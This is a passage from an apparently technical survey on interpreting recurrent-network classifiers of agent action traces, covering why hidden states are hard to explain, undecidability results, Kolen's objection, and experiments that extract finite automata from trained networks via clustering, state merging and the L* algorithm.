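The two versions of CLERNet show that networks trained on different targets can also reach similar accuracy. One learned to associate unstacking A from C with both parts of the goal, and the other learned to associate it with only one part. Their average ranked-first scores are 59.4 and 59.8.

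## Theoretical results on why a recurrent network's state is hard to explain

We can't tell from a benchmark score what a network has stored about a trace, so the obvious step is to inspect its memory. This was easy in the hand-built careful-agent network, which had one cell per fact, but it is much harder in a trained network. Theoretical results also show that some networks' behaviour can't be summarised exactly as a finite automaton, and that checking a proposed summary can take a great deal of computation or even be impossible.

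### Facts spread over several units

The output layer takes a weighted sum of all the units (the entries of the hidden state), so a network can store a fact in a combination of units as easily as in one. Suppose an LSTM has two cells. Both go up by 1 when the agent first picks up the key. If the agent opens the door without a key, the first goes up by 1 and the second goes down by 1. The cells' outputs are a and b, the score for "careful" is 4 − 10(a − b), and the score for "careless" is always 0.

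| What the agent has done | a | b | Score for "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither key nor door | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Key first | 0.76 | 0.76 | 4 |
| Door without a key | 0.76 | −0.76 | −11.2 |
| Door without a key, then key | 0.96 | 0 | −5.6 |

This network gives the right answer in all four situations. But a is 0.76 both for an agent that took the key first and for one that broke the rule, so nobody can interpret a without also looking at b. The encoding is easy to work out with two units, but with a hundred, any weighted combination of units might represent a fact, and there is no list of facts to look for.

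A unit's meaning also varies from one network to another. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) point out in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* that reordering the neurons leaves the computation unchanged. The sign of a cell's value is arbitrary too. Reversing the sign of every weight and constant that feeds a cell's candidate, and of every weight that multiplies the cell's output, makes the cell go to −1 at the key instead of 1 without changing any classification. A finding such as "unit 17 detects keys" therefore holds for one trained network at most.

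Finally, each step mixes the whole previous hidden state with the new action. In an LSTM with 100 units, 40,000 weights connect one hidden state to the next. The effect of an action therefore depends on what came before it. For example, opening the door changes the careful-agent network's answer only if the agent has no key. So "open the door" has no fixed effect on the memory that someone could look up once and use for every trace.

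Second-order networks, which multiply the new action by the previous hidden state, avoid part of this difficulty. In *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023) show that such a network can hold an automaton's transition table directly in its weights, with n + 1 neurons for n states.

### How many states a network can reach

Even a small recurrent network can have too many states to list, so listing them is not a practical alternative to interpreting its units. The number of states is finite because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with D units of k bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. For 10 units of 32 bits, that is about 2 × 10^96 states, far more than the number of atoms in the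 observable universe.

A network will never reach most of these states, but the reachable ones can still be numerous. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives an example with two units, each of which switches on when its own symbol occurs and then stays on. The equivalent automaton has four states, and the number doubles with each extra unit. If a network uses 20 such units to check whether an agent has picked up all of 20 tools, a DFA for this check needs a state for every possible set of tools, or 1,048,576 states.

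However, this network is easy to explain. Each unit has a clear meaning, and an LTLf formula for the same check needs only 20 parts joined by "and", such as "eventually the hammer" and "eventually the saw". A network with too many states for a readable automaton can therefore still have another kind of readable explanation.

The number of reachable states can also grow with the length of the trace. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) analyses an idealised case in which the weights are so large that every gate is fully open or shut. A plain network with k units then has at most 2^k states, however long the trace. For an LSTM with k cells, the number of states can grow in proportion to n^k, where n is the length of the trace, because each cell can keep a running total. Merrill warns that real networks can learn strategies that the idealisation excludes.

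### Counting in an LSTM cell

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, explain how an LSTM cell keeps a running total. Suppose an agent borrows tools from a store, and each of its actions is to pick up a tool, return one or take a step. The forget gate stays at 1, so the cell keeps its old value. The input gate is 1 when the agent picks up or returns a tool and 0 when it takes a step. The candidate is 1 for a pickup and −1 for a return.

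| Action | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s | 0 | any | 2 |
| r | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| r | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent has returned everything if the cell is at 0. An output score of 4 − 10 tanh(c), where c is the cell value, is 4 when nothing is missing and −3.6 when one tool is. (This assumes that the agent can't return more tools than it took.)

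No finite automaton can tell, for traces of any length, whether an agent has returned every tool it picked up. For example, if an automaton has five states, at least two of the six traces with 0 to 5 pick-ups must end in the same state. If these are the traces with 2 and 5 pick-ups, and two returns are added to each, the automaton gives the same answer for both, even though the first agent has returned everything and the second still has three tools. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer traces. Temporal logic doesn't help, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA.

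If no agent holds more than 50 tools, a DFA with 51 states is enough, one for each number of tools from 0 to 50. If there are three kinds of tool, counted separately, with up to 50 of each, the DFA needs 51³ = 132,651 states, while an LSTM needs three cells. The rule is again short: the agent returned as many tools of each kind as it took.

Weiss and colleagues assume that the network stores its state in a fixed number of bits, performs one step for each item it reads, and then classifies the final state in a fixed amount of time. These assumptions fit ordinary use much better than the unlimited precision and time assumed in older proofs that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program. Under the newer assumptions, an LSTM can count, but plain tanh networks and GRUs can't count without limit because their values stay between −1 and 1.

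An LSTM with a fixed number of bits cannot count without limit. In the standard 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so a real LSTM's counter eventually stops increasing. Strictly, then, a real LSTM is a finite automaton. Merrill avoids this problem by letting the number of bits grow slowly with the length of the trace. This limit hardly matters for explaining real classifiers, since few traces contain 16 million pick-ups.

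Imprecise gates are a bigger problem in practice. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with 10 units, to recognise sequences of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256, then began to accept sequences with one b too many. The GRU made this error from n = 39, well within its training range. Plots of the LSTM's cells showed that it used particular cells to count, but its gates did not open and shut fully. For example, if a cell gains 0.99 for each a and loses 0.98 for each b, it ends at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each. The explanation that this LSTM counts is therefore good for short sequences but wrong for long ones.

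### Deciding whether a network and an automaton agree

Ideally, a program would check that an automaton proposed as an explanation of a network agrees with the network on every possible trace. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that this check takes only polynomial time for two DFAs. The difficulty of comparing a network with an automaton depends on the kind of network.

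Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) present the main results in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They study recurrent networks with a single hidden layer, exact fractions as weights, unlimited precision and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. These networks are language models, so they assign each sequence a number, ideally its probability, instead of a class. Marzouk and de la Higuera compare them with probabilistic automata, whose transitions have probabilities.

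Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the equivalence problem for this class is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such network and automaton, whether the two give the same weight to every sequence. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in general. For any program, they construct a network that runs one step of the program for each symbol it reads. While the program is running, the network gives a sequence of n symbols the weight 1/2^(n+1), as does a one-state automaton. If the program stops, the weights differ. An algorithm that could decide whether the two always agree could therefore decide whether the program ever stops.

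The network in the proof has to store the program's entire memory in the digits of its hidden values. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number can hold roughly 15 symbols in this encoding, so the proof doesn't apply to networks that run on ordinary hardware.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves a similar result for classifiers. It is undecidable whether a ReLU network with exact arithmetic accepts any sequence. This is the same as asking whether the network ever disagrees with a one-state automaton that rejects everything. Neither proof covers LSTMs, and Marzouk and de la Higuera list the equivalence problem for sigmoid and tanh language models as open. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, go further and prove that every nontrivial property of input-output behaviour is undecidable for an idealised machine with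 unlimited memory. They add that algorithms may still exist for restricted classes of network.

Other versions of the question are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer them, though sometimes at great cost.

| Question | Kind of network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight as a probabilistic automaton on every sequence? | ReLU language model, unlimited precision | Undecidable |
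| Same weight on every sequence up to a given length? | ReLU language model, unlimited precision | Decidable, EXP-hard |
| Does the probability ever differ by more than c? | Language model whose weights sum to 1 | Decidable |
| Does it differ by more than c on a sequence up to a given length? | The same, including LSTMs and finite precision | Decidable, NP-hard |
| Same label as a DFA on every sequence? | Any classifier with finite precision | Decidable, but with up to 2^(kD) network states to check |

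The third question has a simple algorithm, which goes through the sequences one by one until those covered account for at least 1 − c of the total probability under both the network and the automaton. The network's and the automaton's probabilities for any remaining sequence can then differ by at most c.

The EXP-hardness and NP-hardness results are less discouraging in this setting than those terms suggest. No program can solve every case of an EXP-hard problem in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems. But the EXP-hardness proof uses sequences of a single symbol, with the length limit given in binary, so the work is exponential only in the number of digits in that limit. With a limit of 1,000, there are 1,001 sequences to check. In the NP-hardness proof, the network's output depends only on the length of the sequence. All of the difficulty comes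 from the probabilistic automaton, which can take many paths through the same sequence, so the proof doesn't show that comparing an LSTM with a DFA is hard.

### Kolen's objection

A more basic worry is that an extracted automaton may describe the researcher's choices more than the network. In the early 1990s, researchers began to extract automata by dividing the hidden state space into regions and treating each region as one state. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) made two objections to this method.

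Nearby hidden states can behave quite differently. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and being close together doesn't guarantee this. Kolen ran a small network with three state units from a thousand starting points, all within a distance of 0.01. At first they all gave the output A. Within 17 steps some gave A and others B, and by step 50 the points had spread across the network's whole range. Starting from a smaller region only delays the split. If an automaton treated the starting region as one state, its later outputs would seem random, although the network is deterministic.

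Kolen's other objection uses a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is on the right and l if it is on the left. The record consists of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of almost the same length. Across wheels that spin at different speeds, the runs can have any length, so describing the pattern requires a counter, which a finite automaton doesn't have. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the record has three matching runs, and describing it requires a more powerful kind of grammar, even though the wheels haven't changed.

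The wheel example is a weaker objection for action classifiers than it seems. The observer of the wheel chooses which symbols to record, so a new division produces new data, but a classifier's actions and labels already exist before anyone divides up the hidden states. A bad division can produce a bad automaton, but it can't change what the network outputs for a given trace. Kolen's first objection is more serious, because the regions can group together hidden states that lead to different labels.

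### Testing agreement without trusting the division

The definition that Kolen uses also suggests a reply. A researcher can test whether two traces lead to the same state by adding the same continuation to both and comparing the labels. In the careful-agent example, the network labels both s and k "careful". When d is added to each, the network labels s, d "careless" and k, d "careful", so s and k must lead to different states. This test uses only traces and labels, and it does not depend on how the researcher has divided the hidden states. Some extraction algorithms rely on queries of this kind.

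Two states differ if the same continuation leads to different labels, but matching labels on any finite number of continuations cannot prove that the states are the same. The same is true when comparing a whole automaton with the network. If they agree on 300 random traces, we can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 1 per cent of traces drawn in the same way. This bound does not apply to other kinds of trace.

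Agreement on labels also can't show that the network works internally like the automaton. The 51-state DFA and the counting cell work differently but give the same answers as long as nobody holds more than 50 tools. Kolen's objection therefore still applies to anyone who presents an extracted diagram as a picture of the network's mechanism. Kolen accepts that the network's dynamics may not matter if the goal is only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network.

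### Trained networks and short traces

The undecidability results show that no method works for every network in a class. They rely on networks built to simulate arbitrary programs, and a network trained to recognise an agent's goal may be far simpler.

Van Rossem and Saxe report an encouraging result for a ReLU network with 100 units, which they trained to say whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. This is the same kind of rule as "the agent has picked up a key an even number of times". The training data contained every sequence of up to 10 symbols. During training, separate hidden states merged until the network became a finite automaton, and it then gave correct answers for sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. In all 103,460 merged pairs that Van Rossem and Saxe examined, the two states required the same outputs for every possible continuation, so merging them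 lost no information relevant to the task.

This case is about as favourable as possible, because the rule needs only two states and the training data included every short sequence. According to the theory, states merge only if there is enough data and the initial weights are small, but recorded behaviour usually covers a tiny fraction of the possible traces.

When traces are short and there are few kinds of action, a researcher can test every trace instead of relying on theory. With three kinds of action, there are 88,573 traces of up to 10 actions and about 21.5 million of up to 15, and a computer can run a small LSTM on all of them. This shows for certain whether an automaton gives the same labels as the network on traces up to that length. With many more kinds of action, there are soon too many traces to test, and researchers have to rely on samples. The malware data had 60 distinct system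 calls, which gives about 790 million traces of up to five calls, and the 968 actions in Blocksworld give over 900 million traces of three.

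## Experiments that extract automata from trained networks

Several algorithms build a finite automaton from a trained recurrent network. Most of the experiments use small artificial languages, where the best algorithms recover the correct automaton within seconds. The same algorithms have found mistakes in networks with perfect test scores. In those cases the automaton usually grew to more than a hundred states, or the program ran out of time.

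### Seven languages with known rules

The standard test uses the Tomita grammars, seven rules that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. Each rule accepts or rejects strings of 0s and 1s. Each string corresponds to an action trace, and each symbol in it to an action.

| Grammar | Accepts a string if | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | it contains only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | it is "10" repeated any number of times | 3 |
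| 3 | no odd run of 1s comes just before an odd run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | it never has three 0s in a row | 4 |
| 5 | it has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | it is a run of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run can be empty) | 5 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain why these toy languages are useful. The correct automaton is known, so a researcher can compare the extracted one with it. With recorded behaviour, nobody knows the correct automaton or even whether there is one. If the extracted automaton then looks wrong, the fault could lie in the extraction, the network or the data. With a known rule and a network that follows it, only the extraction can be at fault. (This assumes that the network really does follow the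 rule, which a perfect test score doesn't guarantee.)

The grammars also differ in difficulty. In grammars 5 and 6, changing any one symbol of an accepted string means it should be rejected, so a network has to use every symbol to classify strings correctly. In grammar 4, many such changes don't affect whether the string is accepted.

### Clustering the hidden states

The oldest methods are the ones that divide the hidden states into regions. A common version works like this:

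1. Run the network on many strings and save the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Sort the saved vectors into K groups with k-means. This algorithm places K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. For each group and each symbol, count which group the network moves to next, and keep the most frequent move.
4. Mark a group as accepting if the network accepts most of the strings that end there.
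5. Minimise the result by merging any states that give the same answers for every continuation.

On short traces, the hidden states of the hand-built careful-agent network fall into roughly four clusters: no key, key, broken rule, and broken rule followed by a key. K-means with K = 4 can find all four, and minimisation then merges the last two because the network rejects the agent whatever it does next. With K = 2, the automaton must either mix careful agents with careless ones or fail to distinguish agents that have a key from those that don't.

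In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each unit into equal intervals. This worked for networks with 8 units, but with 50 units, even two intervals per unit give 2^50 regions, or about 10^15.

Both methods fix the regions, or at least their number, before anyone knows whether they are fine enough. This leaves both methods open to Kolen's objection that nearby hidden states can lead to different labels.

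### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with far more states than they need and reduce the number by merging. They sample strings and build a tree with one state for every prefix. For example, the traces s-k-d and d-k give six states: the empty trace, s, s-k, s-k-d, d and d-k. Each state stores the network's label for its prefix and the network's hidden state after reading that prefix.

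The tree only memorises. It can't accept any string outside the sample, so the program has to merge states to make it general. It merges two of them if they meet both of these conditions:

- The network gives them the same label.
- Their hidden states point in almost the same direction. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, and the usual threshold was 0.99.

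If a network stores the same thing before and after a step s, the empty trace and s merge, and the transition for s becomes a loop. The automaton can then process any number of s steps at the start. A final minimisation removes redundant states.

When choosing the threshold for merging states, it is safer to merge too few than too many. On grammar 2, a threshold of 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A threshold of 0.99 left many redundant states, but the automaton was correct, and minimisation reduced it to the right size.

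Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, which is a weakness when it is applied to LSTMs. For example, the single cell that counts borrowed tools outputs 0.76 with one tool missing and 0.96 with two, and the network gives both the same label. The program would merge these two states and lose the number of returns needed. A network with more units may avoid this, but Merrill and Tsilivis tested only plain tanh networks. They suggest extracting automata with counters from LSTMs.

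### L* on the key and the door

The L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the label of one trace. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, for a trace that it labels incorrectly. A teacher answers both kinds of query. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used a trained network as the teacher, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so.

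L* records the answers in a table. Each row is a trace, each column is a suffix, and each entry is the network's label for the trace followed by the suffix. Here is the finished table for the careful-agent classifier.

| Trace | With nothing added | With d added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| s | accept | reject |
| k | accept | accept |
| k, k or k, d or k, s | accept | accept |
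| d | reject | reject |
| d, k or d, d or d, s | reject | reject |

L* starts with only the "nothing added" column, where the empty trace, s and k have the same entry and d has a different one. It therefore proposes a two-state automaton that starts in an accepting state, stays there on k and s, and moves to a permanent rejecting state on d. This automaton accepts any agent that never opens a door.

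The trace k, d is a counterexample, because the network accepts it and the automaton rejects it. L* now looks for the suffix that exposes the error. The automaton puts k and the empty trace in the same state, but the network accepts k followed by d and rejects d alone. L* therefore adds d as a new column.

With both columns, the table has three different rows: accept-reject, accept-accept and reject-reject. L* makes each row a state. To find where a transition leads, it adds the transition's action to the trace and looks up the row for the result. For example, the row for k, d matches the row for k, so an agent with a key stays in the same state when it opens a door. This produces the three-state DFA for the careful agent.

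With a perfect equivalence check, extraction would continue past the three-state DFA, because the leak makes the hand-built network accept an agent that opens a door after about 165 steps without a key. An automaton that reproduced this would have to count the steps, which takes more than 150 states. It would describe the network more accurately than the three-state DFA but would be much harder to read.

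### Finding counterexamples in the hidden states

Membership queries are easy, because the program just runs the network. Equivalence queries are the hard part, since an exact check of a real network is usually out of reach. One option is to test random traces, but these seldom reveal a small difference. Weiss and colleagues use the hidden states to search more cleverly:

1. Put all hidden states in one region.
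2. Run the network and the proposed automaton side by side, first on the empty trace, then on traces of one action, and so on. Record which region the network is in and which state the automaton is in. Explore the continuations of each region only once.
3. If the network and the automaton give a trace different labels, return it as a counterexample.
4. If the same region is paired with two different states of the automaton, find a suffix that gives different labels from those two states. Add it to both traces and run the network on them.
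5. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either trace, return that trace. If it agrees on both, the region is too coarse, so split it and start again.
6. If there are no conflicts left, accept the automaton.

The program splits a region by training a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on each side. Each split adds only one region, so the number of regions grows slowly even if the network has hundreds of units.

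This procedure largely answers Kolen's objection because the regions only guide the search, and the automaton comes from the network's labels. Every counterexample is genuine, and every state in the final automaton exists because the network treated some actual traces differently. But the search can stop too soon, so accepting an automaton doesn't prove that it matches the network.

This can happen with the careful-agent network. Suppose L* has proposed the two-state automaton. The search finds the empty trace and d in the same region, although the automaton puts them in different states. The network's outputs confirm the difference, so the program splits the region. If the split separates only broken rules from unbroken ones, k is still in the same region as the empty trace. The program then never explores what follows k and may accept the wrong automaton.

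Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much finer. They cut along the ten units on which the hidden states differ most, which gives up to 1,024 regions. In the example, cutting along both units separates k from the empty trace, and the program then finds k, d. The precaution doesn't always work. In one of their experiments, the search accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language.

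### Results on the Tomita grammars

Wang and colleagues used k-means to extract automata from several types of network. For each type and grammar, they trained the network from ten random starting points and tried every K from 3 to 15, which gave 130 automata. None of the automata from the LSTM, the GRU or the plain network was correct for grammar 5 or 6. Second-order networks and a related type produced correct automata for both grammars.

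Many more of the extracted automata were also nearly correct than exactly correct. On grammar 2, the automata from plain networks had nearly 100 per cent accuracy, but only about a tenth of them were exactly correct.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates in an LSTM may work like decoders, so that hidden states with different meanings needn't be far apart. This could be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain the results for plain networks, which have no gates. As a baseline, Merrill and Tsilivis applied k-means with K = 20 to plain networks and extracted the correct automaton for both grammars. They trained their networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, whereas Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 12 symbols for these grammars. This difference in training may well matter more than the gates.

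Wang and colleagues compared the automata with the grammar rather than with the network, so they measured accuracy instead of fidelity. If a network had learned a slightly wrong rule, an automaton that matched the network perfectly would count as a failure.

The table shows whether each method found the correct automaton.

| Method and network | Grammars 1 to 4 | Grammars 5 and 6 | Grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
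| k-means, LSTM and GRU (Wang and colleagues) | Sometimes | Never | Sometimes |
| k-means, plain network (Merrill and Tsilivis) | Yes | Yes | No |
| State merging, plain network (Merrill and Tsilivis) | Yes | Yes | In 3 of 5 runs |
| L*, GRU (Weiss and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

State merging needed only 300 strings of 10 symbols for these results. Its automata agreed with the network on an average of 99.6 per cent of test strings for grammar 7, compared with 57 per cent for k-means. L* took less than two seconds per grammar.

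L* also did well on harder languages. Weiss and colleagues generated 54 random automata with 5 or 10 states, trained an LSTM or a GRU on each, and allowed 30 seconds for extraction. In 36 cases, extraction finished and recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. Many of the other extractions ran out of time but still produced an automaton that matched the network very closely. For GRUs trained on the 10-state languages, average fidelity was at least 99.8 per cent, even on strings of 1,000 symbols.

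Omlin and Giles's equal-interval method couldn't finish extracting automata from the GRUs trained on the 10-state languages within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

### Faults in networks that seemed perfect

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on languages with more symbols. One task was to accept strings of letters and brackets if the brackets balance. This is much like the tool store, with an opening bracket for borrowing a tool, a closing bracket for returning one, and letters for everything else. So no finite automaton can do it for unlimited nesting depth.

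L* produced automata that handled increasingly deep nesting, with each counterexample typically adding one level. When the counterexamples came from the search through hidden states, the automata reached a depth of 8 in 400 seconds for both a GRU and an LSTM, and they agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3. Near the end of the run on the GRU, the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings.

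Another test used an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. It correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The program never produced a usable automaton for this network. The automaton it had after about three minutes had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

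Another LSTM was trained to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the end of the 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states.

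Stopping the extraction after 9.5 seconds would have produced a short, readable automaton with 100 per cent fidelity on all 22,000 training and test strings. But that automaton would have described the rule the network was supposed to learn, which differed slightly from the rule it had learned. Explaining a classifier differs from describing an agent in the same way.

The 118-state automaton agreed with the network on more than 99.9 per cent of random strings, but an automaton that rejected every string would score about as well, because random strings almost never contain the five digits in the right order. Fidelity on random traces would be just as uninformative for a rare goal or a rare type of agent.

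Weiss and colleagues call such faults "annoyingly frequent" in networks with perfect scores. They argue that a large automaton reflects real complexity in the network, since every state comes from actual strings. That seems right, but it means a faithful automaton may be too large to be useful as an explanation.

### What longer training does to the states

A network can keep simplifying its hidden states after it has stopped making errors. Merrill and Tsilivis trained plain networks, which reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the training data. They kept training for about 20 more passes and extracted automata along the way. For grammars 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging but before minimisation tended to fall, with some sharp temporary rises. On grammar 6, the program needed far fewer strings to find the correct automaton after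 20 passes than after 2.

They tentatively suggest that training makes the weights grow, which brings a plain network closer to the idealised finite-state one that Merrill analysed.

Mali and colleagues report a similar effect for LSTMs. Using a clustering method, they extracted a stable automaton from LSTMs in 6 of 10 cases, from plain networks in 5 and from second-order networks in 8. When they stopped training soon after the networks reached perfect accuracy, the count fell to 4 for LSTMs and 3 for plain networks. They don't say what the ten cases were, and with so few, a difference of two could easily be chance. Still, the drop is in the direction that Merrill and Tsilivis found.

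Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the data while a network learned to tell whether a string had an odd or even number of 1s. They treated nearly identical hidden states as the same state. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. (For all strings of up to 10 symbols, such a tree has 2,047 states.) The states began merging into a finite automaton only once the training error reached zero.

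With too little data or larger initial weights, the network never developed beyond the tree. It still had no training error, but it did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. The change between the two outcomes was abrupt. Extraction can therefore distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that has memorised examples, even when both have no training error.

Even the successful network kept far more than the two states it needed, because many equivalent states never merged, especially those for short strings. Minimisation reduced the automaton to two states. The two-state diagram therefore accurately describes what the network computes, but it doesn't show all of the network's distinct hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar behaviour with tanh units and with rules from randomly generated automata.

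### Networks trained to use few states

Instead of searching for states afterwards, a researcher can build them into the network. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, add k vectors called centroids, which the network learns along with its other weights. At each step, the network first computes a provisional hidden state u in the usual way. It then compares u with each centroid s(i) and turns the results into probabilities:

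α(i) = exp(u · s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u · s(j)/τ)

Here u · s(i) is the dot product, which is large if the two vectors are long and point the same way, and the sum runs over all k centroids. The new hidden state is the average of the centroids, weighted by these probabilities. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how concentrated the probabilities are. As τ approaches 0, one centroid gets nearly all the weight, and a network without a separate cell state, such as a GRU, becomes a DFA. The researcher can then read off the states and only has to record the transitions.

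The team trained a GRU with 50 centroids on grammars 1 to 4 and 7. In all five cases they recovered the smallest correct DFA, and the network used only as many centroids as it needed. They didn't try grammars 5 and 6, because an ordinary GRU hadn't learned them within an hour. Clustering had failed on these two grammars for LSTMs and GRUs, so the comparison leaves out the hardest cases.

For LSTMs, the centroids restrict the hidden state but not the cell state, which helped on the task of recognising balanced brackets. After training on nesting up to depth 5, an ordinary LSTM misclassified 33.4 per cent of test strings with depths of 10 to 20. A state-regularised LSTM whose gates could also read the cell state misclassified 0.1 per cent. It used mainly two centroids, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and kept the count of open brackets in a cell. A diagram of its two states would leave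 out this count.

Wang and colleagues also tried their method on data with no known rule. On film reviews, the state-regularised LSTM had an error rate of 9.2 per cent, against 10.1 for an ordinary LSTM. The words most likely to send it to one centroid included "worst", "terrible" and "poorly", while "loved" and "realistic" led to another. These word lists are a helpful summary of what the states respond to, but they show little about how the network combines the words over a whole review.

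On images of handwritten digits, which the network received as 784 separate pixels, the best state-regularised LSTM had an error rate of 0.8 per cent. The state-regularised GRU, which can become an exact automaton, had an error rate of 13.6 per cent and hadn't finished learning after the same number of passes. The LSTM was therefore more accurate on this task, but an automaton describes it less completely. The method also can't explain a classifier that is already in use, because the network has to be trained with the centroids.

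### Very large alphabets

A DFA needs a transition for every symbol in every state, which is impossible if the inputs are arbitrary numbers, such as speeds or positions. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label transitions with ranges instead, so a single transition might cover every number from 0 to 10.

The researcher first divides the inputs into a finite number of classes. The program then builds a prefix tree as Merrill and Tsilivis do, except that inputs of the same class share a branch. For each state, the program records a "box", the lowest and highest value of every hidden unit over all the traces that reach that state. It merges states if they have the same label and the centres of their boxes point in similar directions.

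Slimi and colleagues tested this on plain networks, using the Tomita grammars and numeric versions of them. In the numeric version of grammar 4, for instance, a sequence can't contain three consecutive numbers between −10 and 0. The extracted automata all had the right number of states and 100 per cent fidelity.

These tests avoid the hardest step, which is choosing the classes. The numeric versions depend only on which of a few ranges each input falls into, and the researchers defined those ranges themselves. The program can sometimes detect that the classes are too coarse, because two traces with the same sequence of classes get different labels, but it can't suggest better classes.

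### From grammars to action traces

None of these seven studies extracted an automaton from a goal-recognition LSTM or any other network trained on records of agents' actions, so how well the methods would work on such a network is a matter of judgement. There are several reasons to expect problems.

The number of possible actions is the most obvious. Weiss and colleagues' largest alphabet had 38 symbols, while Blocksworld with 22 blocks has 968 actions. Even a small increase can matter. With 50-unit LSTMs and five-state languages, extraction took about three seconds for three symbols and gave automata with five or six states. With five symbols, all three runs hit the 30-second limit, and the automata had between 59 and 115 states. (Networks with 500 units did much better, so the size of the alphabet wasn't the only cause.)

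The L* table would still be manageable. With 968 actions, 100 states and 50 suffixes, it would have about 4.8 million entries, and a computer can run a small LSTM that many times. But a person could not read the automaton's 96,800 transitions without grouping the actions.

Grouping actions would probably help a lot, but the right groups depend on the question. Three classes are enough to track whether C is on B: stacking C on B, unstacking C from B, and everything else. These classes would be useless for a different goal. Grouping by type of action, such as "stack" and "pick up", would be useless for either goal because it discards the names of the blocks.

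L* also runs the network on traces that no agent could produce. Most sequences of Blocksworld actions are impossible, for example because the agent stacks a block it isn't holding. The network was never trained to classify these traces sensibly, and L* would add states to describe whatever output it gives. A planning model could filter out the impossible traces, but many recurrent classifiers are attractive because they don't need one. Clustering and state merging can work from recorded traces alone, so they largely avoid this problem, but they are less thorough.

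Errors are probably a bigger obstacle than the alphabet. Nearly all the networks in the grammar experiments were close to perfect, and Weiss and colleagues report that extraction becomes very slow and produces large automata when a network hasn't generalised properly. GRNet is wrong about a third of the time when it receives 30 per cent of a plan's actions. It always gives the same answer to the same trace, but missing actions make it harder for the network to learn a simple rule. L* has no way to treat irregular answers as errors, so it would try to reproduce all of them.

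Because GRNet has an attention layer, the last hidden state alone doesn't determine the answer, so clustering the LSTM's hidden states would miss part of the computation. GRNet also scores hundreds of facts, while most of these methods are built for networks that output only "accept" or "reject". A researcher could extract a separate automaton for each goal, or a single automaton whose states are labelled with goals.

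A researcher can measure fidelity without knowing the rule the agents use to choose their actions, because the measurement needs only the network and some traces. The researcher still needs a way to check that the extraction method works on networks of this kind. Simulated agents with a known policy could provide part of this check, as long as the network had learned the policy and not a shortcut.

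For now, the most promising use of extraction on action traces is probably looking for faults in the network. The email network never yielded a readable automaton, but "25.net" was enough to reveal a fault. A short trace that the network classifies as careful, even though the agent opens a door without a key, would be just as easy to understand.

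## Perturbation tests of which actions changed the decision

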